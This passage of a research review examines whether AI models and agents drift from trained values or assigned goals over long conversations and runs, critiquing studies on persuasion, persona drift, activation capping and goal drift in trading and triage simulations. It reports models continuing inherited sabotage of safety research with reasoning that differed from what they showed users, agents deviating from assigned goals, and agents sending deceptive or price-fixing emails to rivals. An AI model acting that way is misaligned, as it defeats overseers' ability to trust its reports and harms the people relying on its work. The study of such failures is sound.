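Suppose a is 2 and the model starts at zero. If b is 0, movement accumulates, so the distance after successive turns is 2, 4, 6 and 8 and keeps growing for as long as the conversation continues. If b is −0.5, the distance is 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and it levels off at 4, which is −a/b. If b is −1, the old distance cancels out, so the model responds only to the latest turn. Extreme length is a special danger only if movement accumulates. If movement levels off within ten turns, the rest of a million-token window adds little. If the model responds only to the latest turn, a change of subject should bring it back.

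### Debate, persuasion and reading

Geng and colleagues asked each model a question, gave it a task, and then asked the question again. They measured stated beliefs by having the model choose between two opposing statements or give a rating from 0 to 100. They also measured behaviour by giving the model a job and tools, where each choice of tool implied a view.

Two of the tasks were designed to persuade the model. In the debates, models from different families argued opposite sides. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to convince another with a single technique, such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy. Both tasks used 30 moral dilemmas, based on principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice*, and 30 safety queries that one model would answer and another would refuse. The other two tasks were not meant to persuade. In one, the model read up to 80,000 words of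 political writing. In the other, it used a research agent to look into a political or historical figure. The questions for these two tasks came from political surveys.

The table gives the share of cases in which the stated belief changed, then the share in which the behaviour changed. The persuasion figures are for persuasion by supplying facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
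|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% / 40.6% | 72.7% / 43.3% | 13.5% / 10.1% | 1.7% / 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% / 40.0% | 27.2% / 37.8% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 10.6% / 14.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% / 23.9% | 37.8% / 25.0% | 12.2% / 9.1% | 10.1% / 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% / 17.8% | 24.4% / 19.4% | 6.7% / 15.6% | 5.3% / 10.8% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% / 23.3% | 10.8% / 24.7% |
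| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% / 25.6% | 9.5% / 23.6% |

Research is the closest of the four to ordinary use, and it changed stated beliefs least in every model. Geng and colleagues think this is because the research agent collected short excerpts and summaries instead of whole texts. But the gap between 72.7% and 1.7% for GPT-5 overstates the effect of persuasion, because the two figures come from different questions. Models may hold firmer positions on gun control than on a moral dilemma written for the experiment.

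The behaviour figures are harder to interpret. GPT-5's stated beliefs changed eight times as often after reading as after research, but its choice of tools changed about equally often after both. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show a similar pattern. Some of the change in tool choice may be ordinary variation in which tool a model picks when asked twice. None of the four tasks provides a baseline for that variation, as a ten-round conversation about something irrelevant would have.

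Claude Sonnet 4 often refused the safety queries and tended to persuade its partner that the request might be harmful. Some of GPT-5's changes were therefore probably shifts towards more caution rather than a loss of trained values.

Geng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 after 2 to 10 rounds of persuasion. The models' stated beliefs moved early and then levelled off, while their behaviour kept changing as the rounds went on. The behavioural result is some of the best evidence that change accumulates over a conversation. It would also be consistent with the S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues fitted if models have a stronger prior against acting on a view than against agreeing with it, because a stronger prior delays the switch. A tester who stopped after two rounds and asked only for opinions would miss most of the change in behaviour.

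As the models read more conservative writing, from 5,000 tokens up to 80,000, the share of beliefs that changed generally rose. With progressive writing, the shift usually came early or not at all. The models' starting positions may explain the difference. GPT-5 initially chose the conservative answer on only 21.6% of the questions, so conservative writing had more answers to change.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the relevant passages caused the shift. For each survey question, they blanked out the 200 sentences closest to it in meaning. Grok 4 still changed its answer in 90% of cases after conservative texts, the same as with the full text. They conclude that the overall framing of a long text matters more than specific information. But when they gave Grok 4 only the ten closest sentences, it changed its answer in 76.7% of cases, so most of the effect, at least for that model,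 didn't depend on a long text.

GPT-5 gave all of these second answers while the debate or book was still in its context, so they don't show how it would answer if someone deleted the persuader's arguments and kept only GPT-5's own replies. That experiment would test whether the model's concessions could sustain the new position.

### Fading attention and the plateau

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues found that models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), they hypothesised that attention decay caused this drift. A model divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens in its context, so as the conversation grows, the system prompt tends to get a smaller share and newer text outweighs it.

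Attention decay can explain how a model loses an assigned persona, but not how it loses a trained disposition. If anything, a model that stops attending to its system prompt should behave more as it was trained to. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites a second 2024 study in which models forgot users' constraints and went back to their default behaviour. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) similarly found that assigned personas faded over long dialogues in knowledge, style and consistency. It also found that, in conversations about the persona, the quality of general answers converged on that of the model with no persona.

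This account also implies that drift from the assigned persona should stop at the trained default once the system prompt has no influence left. A plateau like the one Dongre and colleagues reported is therefore compatible with attention decay, although they presented it as a challenge to the common view that drift keeps growing.

They compared a test model with GPT-4.1, which they treated as a stable guide to what the user's goal required. Both models received the same conversation, and D(t) was the KL divergence between their probabilities for the next tokens, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. Their full equation is

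D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

where g is the systematic change, η is bounded noise and δ is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder. If g pulls large distances back down, D settles around a level where the average change is zero. Replacing g with a straight line gives the simpler equation above.

In one test, two Llama models and a small Qwen model rewrote a passage for eight turns. The instructions required three bullet points, an academic tone and 100 to 200 words, but successive messages asked for something more conversational or for a personal anecdote. In a second test, the models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight. In both tests, the models' divergence from GPT-4.1 fluctuated within limits and sometimes fell slightly. Because the measure compares probabilities instead of finished answers, it could in principle detect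 divergence gradually building up before a model's behaviour visibly changed.

The evidence for a pull back towards equilibrium is weaker than the evidence against runaway growth. If the distances at successive turns were independent random draws around an average, a lower value would usually follow a high one, and the fitted b would be −1. Three of the six slopes that Dongre and colleagues report are within 0.05 of that value. Those three results fit a model with no restoring force, whose distance at one turn hardly depends on the turn before. Another slope, for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, was −2.44. Taken literally, that means the deviation changes sign and grows by 44% every turn instead of settling at a stable level. Eight turns are probably too few to estimate these slopes well.

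The plateau may also reflect differences between the models that were there from the start. Llama and GPT-4.1 assign different probabilities to the same words, and that difference would look like an equilibrium even if neither model drifted. The goals came from the prompt, so these results don't measure movement away from trained values. Dongre and colleagues distinguish the context drift they study from a departure from intended values.

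### What reminders do

Dongre and colleagues restated the goal to the simulated customers at turns 4 and 7. Average divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In some conversations, divergence rose again afterwards. The estimated equilibrium divergence fell from 1.8 to 0.6 for GPT-4.1 and from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama, but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B Llama. Reminders usually helped, but the claim that they lower the equilibrium doesn't hold for every model.

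If drift kept accumulating, an early reminder should wear off and repeated reminders should do better. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* compared the two. Repeated reminders improved the main safety score by 0.55 points over a matched control, but differed from a single framing message by only 0.03 points, well within the margin of error. The pilot was small and used synthetic users, so it could have missed a modest benefit from repetition.

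A reminder can also help for reasons unrelated to its content. In coding sessions, the short reminder that Ding and colleagues used to restore the assistant's manner also improved compliance with four formatting rules by 8.1 percentage points. An exchange with the same structure that didn't mention the persona worked just as well. Luthra's study of delusions also showed that corrections don't always last.

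### The Assistant Axis

Evidence that a model responds to the latest turn comes mainly from its internal activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that shows how far it is behaving as the default Assistant rather than as some other character.

The researchers had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five prompts, which gave 1,200 answers. They kept the answers that expressed the role and averaged the activations to get one vector per role. They then did the same for answers in the model's normal voice. Subtracting the average of the role vectors from the normal vector gave the Assistant Axis. A reply's position is its projection onto this axis, and a high value means the model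 is close to its usual persona.

Two checks suggest that the axis is more than a by-product of this procedure. In all three models, it lay close to the direction along which the characters differed most. Moving a model's activations along the axis also changed the model's behavior. When asked to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen, but after the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

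Lu and colleagues then had frontier models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Conversations about coding and writing kept the three models being tested close to the Assistant. Conversations that resembled therapy, or that explored whether the AI was self-aware, moved all three well away from it. The messages that did this most reliably included emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests for a particular literary voice. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model where it was. Since nobody was trying to break the model's safety training, this is good evidence that some ordinary subjects create the kind of pressure premise 4 requires and others don't.

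The study's most important result on accumulation comes from a regression on the content of users' messages. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the model's next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

If effects accumulated, each message would shift the model from its existing position. The message's content should then predict the size of the shift, while the position would depend on everything that came before. Lu and colleagues found instead that content predicted the position better than the size of the shift, as one would expect if the model largely takes up whatever position suits the current message. The 10% figure is unsurprising on that reading, because the size of a shift also depends on the previous message, which set the starting point.

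Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the latest message depends on the earlier conversation. For example, a user who complains that the model is still hedging must have seen it hedge before. The regression would attribute to the latest message any influence that earlier turns had on both the user and the model. Mehta and colleagues found signs in their chat logs that the chatbot's replies influence what the user writes next. A statistical model in which the chatbot's delusional messages made the user's next messages more likely to be delusional fitted the data much better than one without that influence. A conversation could therefore keep moving in one direction even if the chatbot responded only to the latest message, because each reply would help to produce a more extreme message from the user. In the opening equation, a would grow from turn to turn while b stayed at −1.

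One of Lu and colleagues' examples also suggests that earlier turns matter. A user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it consistently answered unethical requests. The user then asked a series of ordinary questions, including how a hobby trader should do research. After Qwen had answered several of these, its position returned to the normal range, but its behaviour recovered only partly. It refused a request for help with a fake passport in half of the repeated trials.

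### Holding the model in its normal range

Position on the axis is related to harmful answers but doesn't measure values. When Lu and colleagues assigned Qwen a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second, replies from close to the Assistant end were very rarely harmful. Further away, how often replies were harmful depended on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across the three models, the correlation between position and harmful answers ranged from 0.39 to 0.52.

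To test whether the movement contributes to the harm, the researchers prevented it. At selected layers of the model, they replaced the activations h with

h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the lowest position they allow. Suppose v has length one and τ is 4. If the position is 6, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is 1, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds three units of v and brings the position back up to 4. The researchers set τ at roughly the average position of a normal Assistant reply and call the method activation capping.

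Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on a set of role-play prompts designed to defeat safety training, without lowering performance on four tests of ability. Those prompts were short. The evidence for long conversations comes only from case studies, in which the researchers replayed the user's messages to a capped model. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were discovering a new kind of AI mind and mentioned that their family was worried. The uncapped Qwen called the user a pioneer, while the capped Qwen hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In other cases, uncapped models encouraged users to withdraw, and capped models suggested contact with other people instead.

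These cases suggest that long conversations lead to harmful replies partly by changing the model's persona, since the same messages led to less harm when the model couldn't leave its normal range. A real user might have written different messages to a more cautious model, so replaying the original messages can't show how the whole conversation would have gone. None of the three models was a frontier model or reasoned before answering.

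### The same message after different histories

A tester can separate the influence of the latest message from that of the history by sending the same message after two different conversations. Chen (2026) did this in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* with small open models of 7 to 9 billion weights, and measured whether the model encouraged users to rely on other people or presented itself as their only support.

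Chen used a system prompt to establish one of two stances over several turns, then replaced it with a generic prompt and continued both versions of the conversation with identical neutral messages. At intervals, Chen copied each version, added a fixed neutral question, scored the reply and discarded the copy, so the measurement couldn't affect later turns. The two versions remained about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale, whereas a model that responded only to the latest message would have shown no gap.

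The gap didn't widen with length either, reaching its full size within about six turns in conversations of up to 36. Shuffling the turns that had established the stance made no difference. When later turns disturbed the stance, deleting them restored it, but leaving them in place and waiting produced almost no recovery. This looks like a running total with strongly diminishing returns, and it conflicts with the idea that the model returns to normal on its own.

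The stance persists through later turns but depends completely on the text that supports it. A single assertion was much less persistent, losing about 80% of its effect each turn. Chen found that the system prompt wasn't essential, because a conversation already written in a dependent style had a similar lasting effect under a generic prompt. Work-related chats scored consistently low. The measure calls for caution, since human raters agreed well on extreme replies but hardly at all on those in the middle, where most ordinary conversations would fall.

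Chen's result and the Assistant Axis regression are compatible if they describe different parts of the variation. When a conversation switches from debugging to grief, the model's position changes a great deal, and the latest message is enough to predict the change. Within one subject, or when the latest message is neutral, the earlier conversation may matter more. The Assistant Axis regression left between 23% and 47% of the variation unexplained, so the earlier conversation could still have a substantial effect.

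On this evidence, change usually levels off when a history persists. GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4's stated beliefs and the relational stance Chen measured all levelled off within ten turns. Position on the Assistant Axis mostly depended on the latest message, and much of what Dongre and colleagues measured probably did too. Change accumulated in tool choices during persuasion and in beliefs during long reading of conservative material, two cases where the text kept pushing in the same direction. Premise 4 therefore looks weak for mixed conversations and more plausible when a persuader persists or when a user and a model keep encouraging each other.

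### Companions, care assistants and released models

AI companions might show the strongest effects of history because people return to them every day. In July 2026, Venkit and colleagues published ANCHOR, an audit of AI companions' consistency that covered 2,008 conversations, 27 personas and three memory set-ups. According to *RealCompanion* (2026), the companions scored 44.4% on trajectory accuracy, and their recall of the user's state was close to chance with every kind of memory. These totals show that companions are unreliable, but not whether they get worse as a relationship continues. The poor recall suggests that a model may not use a long history even when it is stored.

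*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) provides better evidence of when drift occurs. It examined 449 sessions of AI-assisted care for older adults and labelled every turn in which the assistant departed from its intended function, boundaries or process. In five of the six session types, these departures were rare at the start and most common in the later middle. In physical wellness sessions, they rose from 3% of turns in the first tenth to 38% between 60% and 70% of the way through.

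That rise most likely occurs because the middle of a wellness session contains more questions that draw the assistant out of its role. Accumulation fits less well, because drift peaked before the end and stayed at or below 11% throughout the social sessions. The 214 episodes of drift lasted about two turns on average, so the assistant usually returned to its role soon afterwards.

Recent system cards discuss long conversations only in general terms. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 behaves in line with Opus 4.8 over multiple turns, and that safety instructions in its own app's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, in tests of potentially harmful requests, the model tended to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in the conversation than previous models did. In that case, the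 conversation history supports the trained disposition, because a series of individually innocent questions can reveal what the user is trying to do.

Nearly all the controlled experiments here are much shorter than a long relationship. *RealCompanion* could support longer ones because it includes every message that ten people sent to an AI companion over several months. A researcher could replay those messages to a current model and, as Chen did, pause at intervals to ask a copy the same neutral question. If the answers kept shifting after the first few weeks, that would be much better evidence that changes accumulate than ten rounds of debate can provide.

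## How agents keep or lose an assigned goal over long runs

Premise 4 holds for agents only if their own earlier steps and the results from their tools keep pushing in the same direction. Researchers have tested this mainly by putting a goal in an agent's system prompt, adding something that works against it, and measuring how well the agent keeps to the goal. These experiments mostly test one part of the context against another, and almost none directly tests whether a long run can override values trained into the weights.

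### The trading simulation

Arike and colleagues designed their stock-trading simulation so that an agent's two possible goals, minimising emissions and maximising profit, conflict. Each quarter, the agent gets a budget and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, looks up the companies' emissions with a tool, and buys and sells stocks. In one sample quarter, analysts expected the heavy emitters to grow by 8% to 11% and the companies that absorb carbon by less than 2%. The agent should therefore buy only the absorbers if its goal is to minimise emissions, and only the emitters if its goal is to maximise profit.

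The researchers score each run against a baseline run in which the agent has the same goal, an empty portfolio and nobody pressing it to change. Let φ be the share of the available money that the agent puts into stocks that suit its goal. Then

drift through action = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_test)

Suppose the agent has $500 million to invest. If it puts $400 million into suitable stocks in the baseline and $300 million in the test, φ falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the score is 0.2. A separate score covers stocks that the agent should have sold. If ψ is the share of the final portfolio that suits the other goal, then

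drift through inaction = max(0, ψ_test − ψ_baseline)

An agent that ends with 45% of its portfolio in heavy emitters, against 5% in the baseline, scores 0.4.

Very small scores mean little, because Arike and colleagues set negative values of either score to zero before averaging over 20 pairs of runs. If an agent was as faithful as its baseline overall but randomly landed 0.1 above or below it in each pair, it would still score 0.05.

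### Pressure from outside

The simplest test lasted 30 quarters. News articles, investors and colleagues argued against the agent's goal without ordering it to change, and if it began to drift, further articles praised the fund's new direction. When the system prompt contained only a plain instruction to maximise profit, all four models drifted a long way towards cutting emissions, with drift scores from 0.51 to 0.93. When the assigned goal was cutting emissions and the pressure was towards profit, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37.

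Adding a few sentences to the system prompt, telling the agent that it had only one goal and should completely ignore the other, removed nearly all of this drift. The agents may therefore have been guessing at what their employer wanted. A manager told only to maximise a fund's profits, who then received a stream of letters about environmental damage, might reasonably conclude that their employer also cared about the environment. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, responded most to the firmer wording, which fits this explanation.

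The comparison also exaggerates the effect of the pressure. Every baseline run used the firmer prompt, so an agent with the plain prompt had both a weaker instruction and more people arguing with it than its baseline did. It might have bought some green stocks even if nobody had written to it.

### A temporary goal that should end

To look for early signs of intrinsification, Arike and colleagues told the agent to maximise profit until the firm managed $5 billion, then immediately switch to minimising emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The firm reached the threshold after 2 to 64 quarters regardless of the agent's actions, and the agent had to check the total to notice. By then, the agent held more than 95% of its portfolio in profitable stocks. The researchers always used the firmer prompt and scored the ten quarters after the threshold was reached.

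| Model | Drift under pressure, plain prompt, profit goal | Drift after a temporary profit goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 0.9 | none through action, minimal through inaction |
| GPT-4o | above 0.9 | substantial after long phases |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | almost none through action without pressure, growing through inaction |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | substantial after 16 quarters |

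Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the two models that drifted most under the plain prompt, yet it never scored above zero for action in 240 runs with a temporary goal, including runs that began with more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking. If each model had a general level of goal stability across situations, the models should have ranked in roughly the same order in both columns.

Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, spent its new money correctly but kept more of its old stocks as the temporary phase got longer. Arike and colleagues suggest that agents may share the human tendency to treat an omission as less serious than an act. But omissions are also easier to make, because buying is part of the routine in most quarters, whereas the agent has to decide for itself to start selling. An agent that overlooked one line of its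 instructions would get the same score as one that had come to prefer profit.

The researchers also asked each agent at the end to state the goal it was following. When agents faced pressure after the temporary goal, GPT-4o mini stated a goal that had drifted in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Without that pressure, agents that misstated their goal nearly always described a blend of profit and low emissions.

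Some of these answers show that an agent can drift without forgetting its instructions. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly described both phases of its instructions, then said it was now choosing stocks purely for growth and returns. In another, the question led GPT-4o to review its portfolio and pick out two of its highest-emitting holdings to sell. The question hadn't mentioned emissions, so that agent needed very little correction.

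### Copied patterns and distant instructions

A longer temporary phase puts more text between the system prompt and the decision, and adds examples of the agent buying heavy emitters. To find out which matters, Arike and colleagues replaced the phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was mostly far lower, so distance in tokens explains little of the original result. Haiku's drift through inaction was an exception.

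Arike and colleagues concluded that agents drift mainly by copying patterns in their context, because drift also rose in the test that replaced the agent's earlier actions with meaningless text. The evidence for this is weak. An agent that copies gibberish can't call its trading tools, so it automatically gets the maximum drift score. The researchers also checked whether drift in this test rose and fell with the original drift across five phase lengths, and found correlations from 0.16 to 0.89. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only one did. Any two scores that both grow with phase length would correlate anyway. Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

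In a less prominent but more convincing test, the researchers emptied the agent's context when the temporary phase ended, kept its portfolio and system prompt, and applied no outside pressure. Drift no longer rose significantly with the length of the phase. The agent still faced the same complicated portfolio, so the cause of the rise must have been in the deleted text. That text may have supplied examples to copy or worked in some other way, but its effect lasted only while it remained in the context.

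### Newer models and inherited records

In March 2026, Menon and colleagues repeated the trading experiments with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They told each agent to maximise profit and pressed it for 30 quarters to care about the environment. Their prompt was more explicit than the firmer one from 2025. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted, but GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still did.

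The researchers then gave the newer models a 30-quarter record in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten quarters under the same pressure. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. All the models continued the same record, so the ten runs per model can't show how often other records of drift would have this effect.

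In another version, GPT-4o mini pursued a temporary emissions goal for 32 quarters, then worked for ten more when it should have switched to profit. A newer model then took over. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters, although Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning also did so when the temporary phase lasted 16 quarters. Most of the others put all their new money into profitable stocks but kept the green stocks they had inherited.

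Menon and colleagues score this as drift, using the formula

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable stocks − money in unsuitable stocks) / total

Suppose an agent inherits $80 million of unsuitable stocks and puts $20 million of new money into suitable ones. Its score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (20 − 80)/100 = 0.8, close to the worst possible score of 1, even though it invested all the new money correctly. Some models may not have realised that they were supposed to sell. GPT-5 mini followed its goal consistently when the prompt stated that existing holdings counted as part of the budget, but struggled without that statement. For most other models, the wording made little difference.

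An operator who hands a half-finished task from a cheap model to a stronger one creates much the same situation. An agent's resistance to pressure during its own runs is a poor guide to how it will behave after the handoff. Its ability to recognise that the work it has taken over went wrong matters more.

### Reversing the goal

A model might be more easily influenced by its own record than by another model's, since earlier research suggests that some models recognise and favour their own writing. To test this, Menon and colleagues had each model maximise profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the original system prompt to minimising emissions. The model continued for ten more quarters, with pressure always directed against the current goal. They counted it as having switched if its average drift from the old profit goal was above 0.8.

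The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably and immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept making money. With reasoning, Sonnet was good at switching.

This is one of the clearest cases of a record of past behaviour outweighing an instruction. The new goal was at the top of the context throughout, followed by 15 quarters of behaviour that consistently went against it. But the situation was unusual, because nobody had told the agent that its system prompt had been edited, and its entire history contradicted the new prompt. Menon and colleagues can't tell whether the models overlooked the new goal or decided to stick with the old one.

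Reasoning didn't reliably protect against drift elsewhere. It reduced the drift that models inherited from GPT-4o mini's record under pressure, but it didn't help Sonnet after it inherited the temporary goal.

It is also unclear why GPT-5.1 resists drift. Developers train models to rank the operator's instructions above later text, and GPT-5.1 might have learned this better. To check, the researchers put a profit goal in the system prompt and followed it with a user message asking for lower emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, even though inherited records easily made it drift. The Gemini models mostly followed the user, even though they had handled the reversed goal well. How closely a model follows the system prompt may explain the GPT models' results, but it doesn't predict which other models will drift.

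### Insured patients first

Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room in which the agent must keep insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in the queue. New patients arrive at every step, critical patients have a 20% chance of dying at each step, and the agent receives messages urging it to go by medical need instead. The drift score is the share of insured-uninsured pairs that the agent puts in the wrong order. Three insured and two uninsured patients make six pairs. Moving one uninsured patient to the front of a correctly ordered queue puts three of those pairs in the wrong order, for a score of 0.5.

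Most of the newer models followed the rule for all 45 steps, but Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning did not. They also recovered from inherited records much better than in the trading simulation. After a record of drift under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. After a record with a temporary goal, Gemini 2.5 Flash also failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. They ran this simulation only five times per model, compared with ten for the trading simulation.

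In this simulation, a model drifts when it treats the sickest patients first, which its training presumably favours. Yet most of the models kept following a rule that left critical patients waiting, and some of those patients died. This suggests that trained values don't always override an objectionable instruction. But developers also train models to follow operators' instructions, and a model may obey a harsh rule more readily if it suspects that the patients aren't real.

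### Coding rules that oppose trained values

The coding agents that Saebo and colleagues tested gave up some instructions much more readily. The comments planted in their code ranged from a colleague's tip to a notice that outside auditors had flagged the software's output as critical. In the privacy experiment, the rule required the agent to export user records without anonymising them, which an agreement authorised.

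GPT-5 mini never broke that rule without comments, but broke it almost every time when the comments favoured privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted significantly. When the rule instead required anonymising and the comments argued that raw data were more useful, these two models almost never broke it.

Training could produce this lopsided result if its influence adds to that of the instruction and the comments. Suppose an instruction adds 6 to the log-odds of following it, training adds 4 in favour of privacy, and each comment adds 0.5 in the direction it argues for. An agent told not to anonymise starts at 6 − 4 = 2, so it complies 88% of the time. After four comments in favour of privacy it complies 50% of the time, and after eight, 12%. An agent told to anonymise starts at 6 + 4 = 10 and still complies 99.8% of the time after eight comments against privacy.

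These numbers are invented, but they fit the earlier reading of this study, in which most of the drift was towards what training favours.

The measurements leave some doubt about how much accumulation mattered. The tasks came in random order, so the rise in violations can't simply reflect harder tasks at the end. But by the later tasks, an agent's context contained both more comments and more of its own violations, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The asymmetry also wasn't universal, since Haiku hardly ever broke a rule that favoured speed over security, even with comments against it.

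GPT-5 mini was tested in both the coding and the emergency room experiments. It abandoned its assigned rule when doing so protected privacy, but not when doing so would have saved simulated patients. This may be because developers train coding models directly on habits such as protecting user data, and much less on running a hospital queue. If so, how an agent handles a conflict between its instructions and its values may depend heavily on whether its training covered similar work.

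### Sabotage already under way

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, comes closer to testing trained dispositions, because a developer would want its models not to secretly sabotage safety research whatever their system prompts contain. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026) describes how four Claude models behaved as research agents inside an AI company.

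None of the four models started sabotage unprompted. When given a record in which sabotage had already begun, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. But in the trading simulation, several models routinely continued the drift in an inherited record. An inherited record seems much less likely to override training against a behavior than to override a goal set in a prompt, though the two experiments used different models and very different tasks.

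The low rates are only partly reassuring, because a model that doesn't actively continue sabotage hasn't necessarily reported it. When the record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, in 65% of cases its reasoning didn't match what it presented to users, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI also found that all the models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they would in real use.

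Opus 4.7's result suggests that susceptibility to an inherited record can change between model versions, which would fit the earlier finding that training can flatten the many-shot curve for insults.

### Breakdowns in a short window

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) found no clear correlation between when agents broke down and when their context windows filled up. If full contexts caused the breakdowns, they should cluster around that point. Each agent started with $500 and a simulated vending machine, paid $2 a day, and could order stock, set prices and write to suppliers for up to 2,000 messages. A typical run used about 25 million tokens in total, but the agent could see only the most recent 30,000, though it could also store notes.

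Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. Every model had at least one run that went off course, and the agents rarely recovered.

Sonnet's shortest run ended after about 18 simulated days. The agent believed an order had arrived before it had, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It also misremembered the rules and thought that ten days without sales would end the business. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, sent increasingly urgent emails to imaginary executives and announced that the business was closing. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI.

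This agent did stop running the business, so in a sense it lost its assigned goal. But the trouble started with a mistake about a delivery date, and each alarmed message then gave the agent more reason to be alarmed. The process resembles the double counting described under premise 3 more than a gradual change in what the agent wanted. Backlund and Petersson showed that an agent can break down without a full context window, but their window of 30,000 tokens was too short to test whether one of a million adds dangers of its own.

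### Failing at a task and changing goals

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, but compounding errors can cause this even when an agent's goal stays the same, so these failures don't by themselves show drift. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and can't repair a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it finishes a hundred steps only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes 90% of the time. Sinha and colleagues emphasise that a small gain in accuracy per step therefore allows a much longer task.

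*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured this kind of decay in nine models, most of them small or old by current standards. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% with sixteen. In the study's longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of the run to 44% in the last, so performance decayed faster than a constant error rate per step would predict.

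Mittal also varied how much of the history the models could see on three other tasks. Success fell more steeply with the number of steps when the models saw only a shortened history, because shortening it removed earlier work they still needed. If long context had caused the decline, shortening the history should have helped. When all the instructions arrived in a single message, performance started lower but declined at about the same rate as in the ordinary version. On these tasks, the number of dependent steps mattered more than the amount of text.

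Many measures of long runs don't separate these failures from changes of goal. Chen and colleagues define coherence as keeping actions consistent with a single evolving picture of the goal and the plan, so an agent can lose coherence by drifting, forgetting a commitment or contradicting itself. Vending-Bench 2 scores a simulated year by the agent's bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, even the top models earn only a small fraction of the roughly $63,000 that a strong human strategy could reach. A low balance might come from careless haggling, a late delivery or an agent that stopped pursuing profit.

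The direction of an agent's errors is more informative. Mistakes about a delivery or a sum should show no consistent direction, whereas an agent with a new goal should keep erring in that goal's favour. The trading simulation can reveal this pattern when agents buy the wrong stocks. It is much less useful when they fail to sell, because an agent that prefers profit and an agent that missed a step end up with the same portfolio.

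### A year of competing by email

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 20 simulations, each lasting a simulated year, in which agents from a pool of 13 models ran rival vending businesses and could email one another. The agents had instructions to make a profit but none for or against deception or collusion, so any honesty they showed towards competitors had to come mainly from training. The researchers classified 12.6% of 2,583 emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices.

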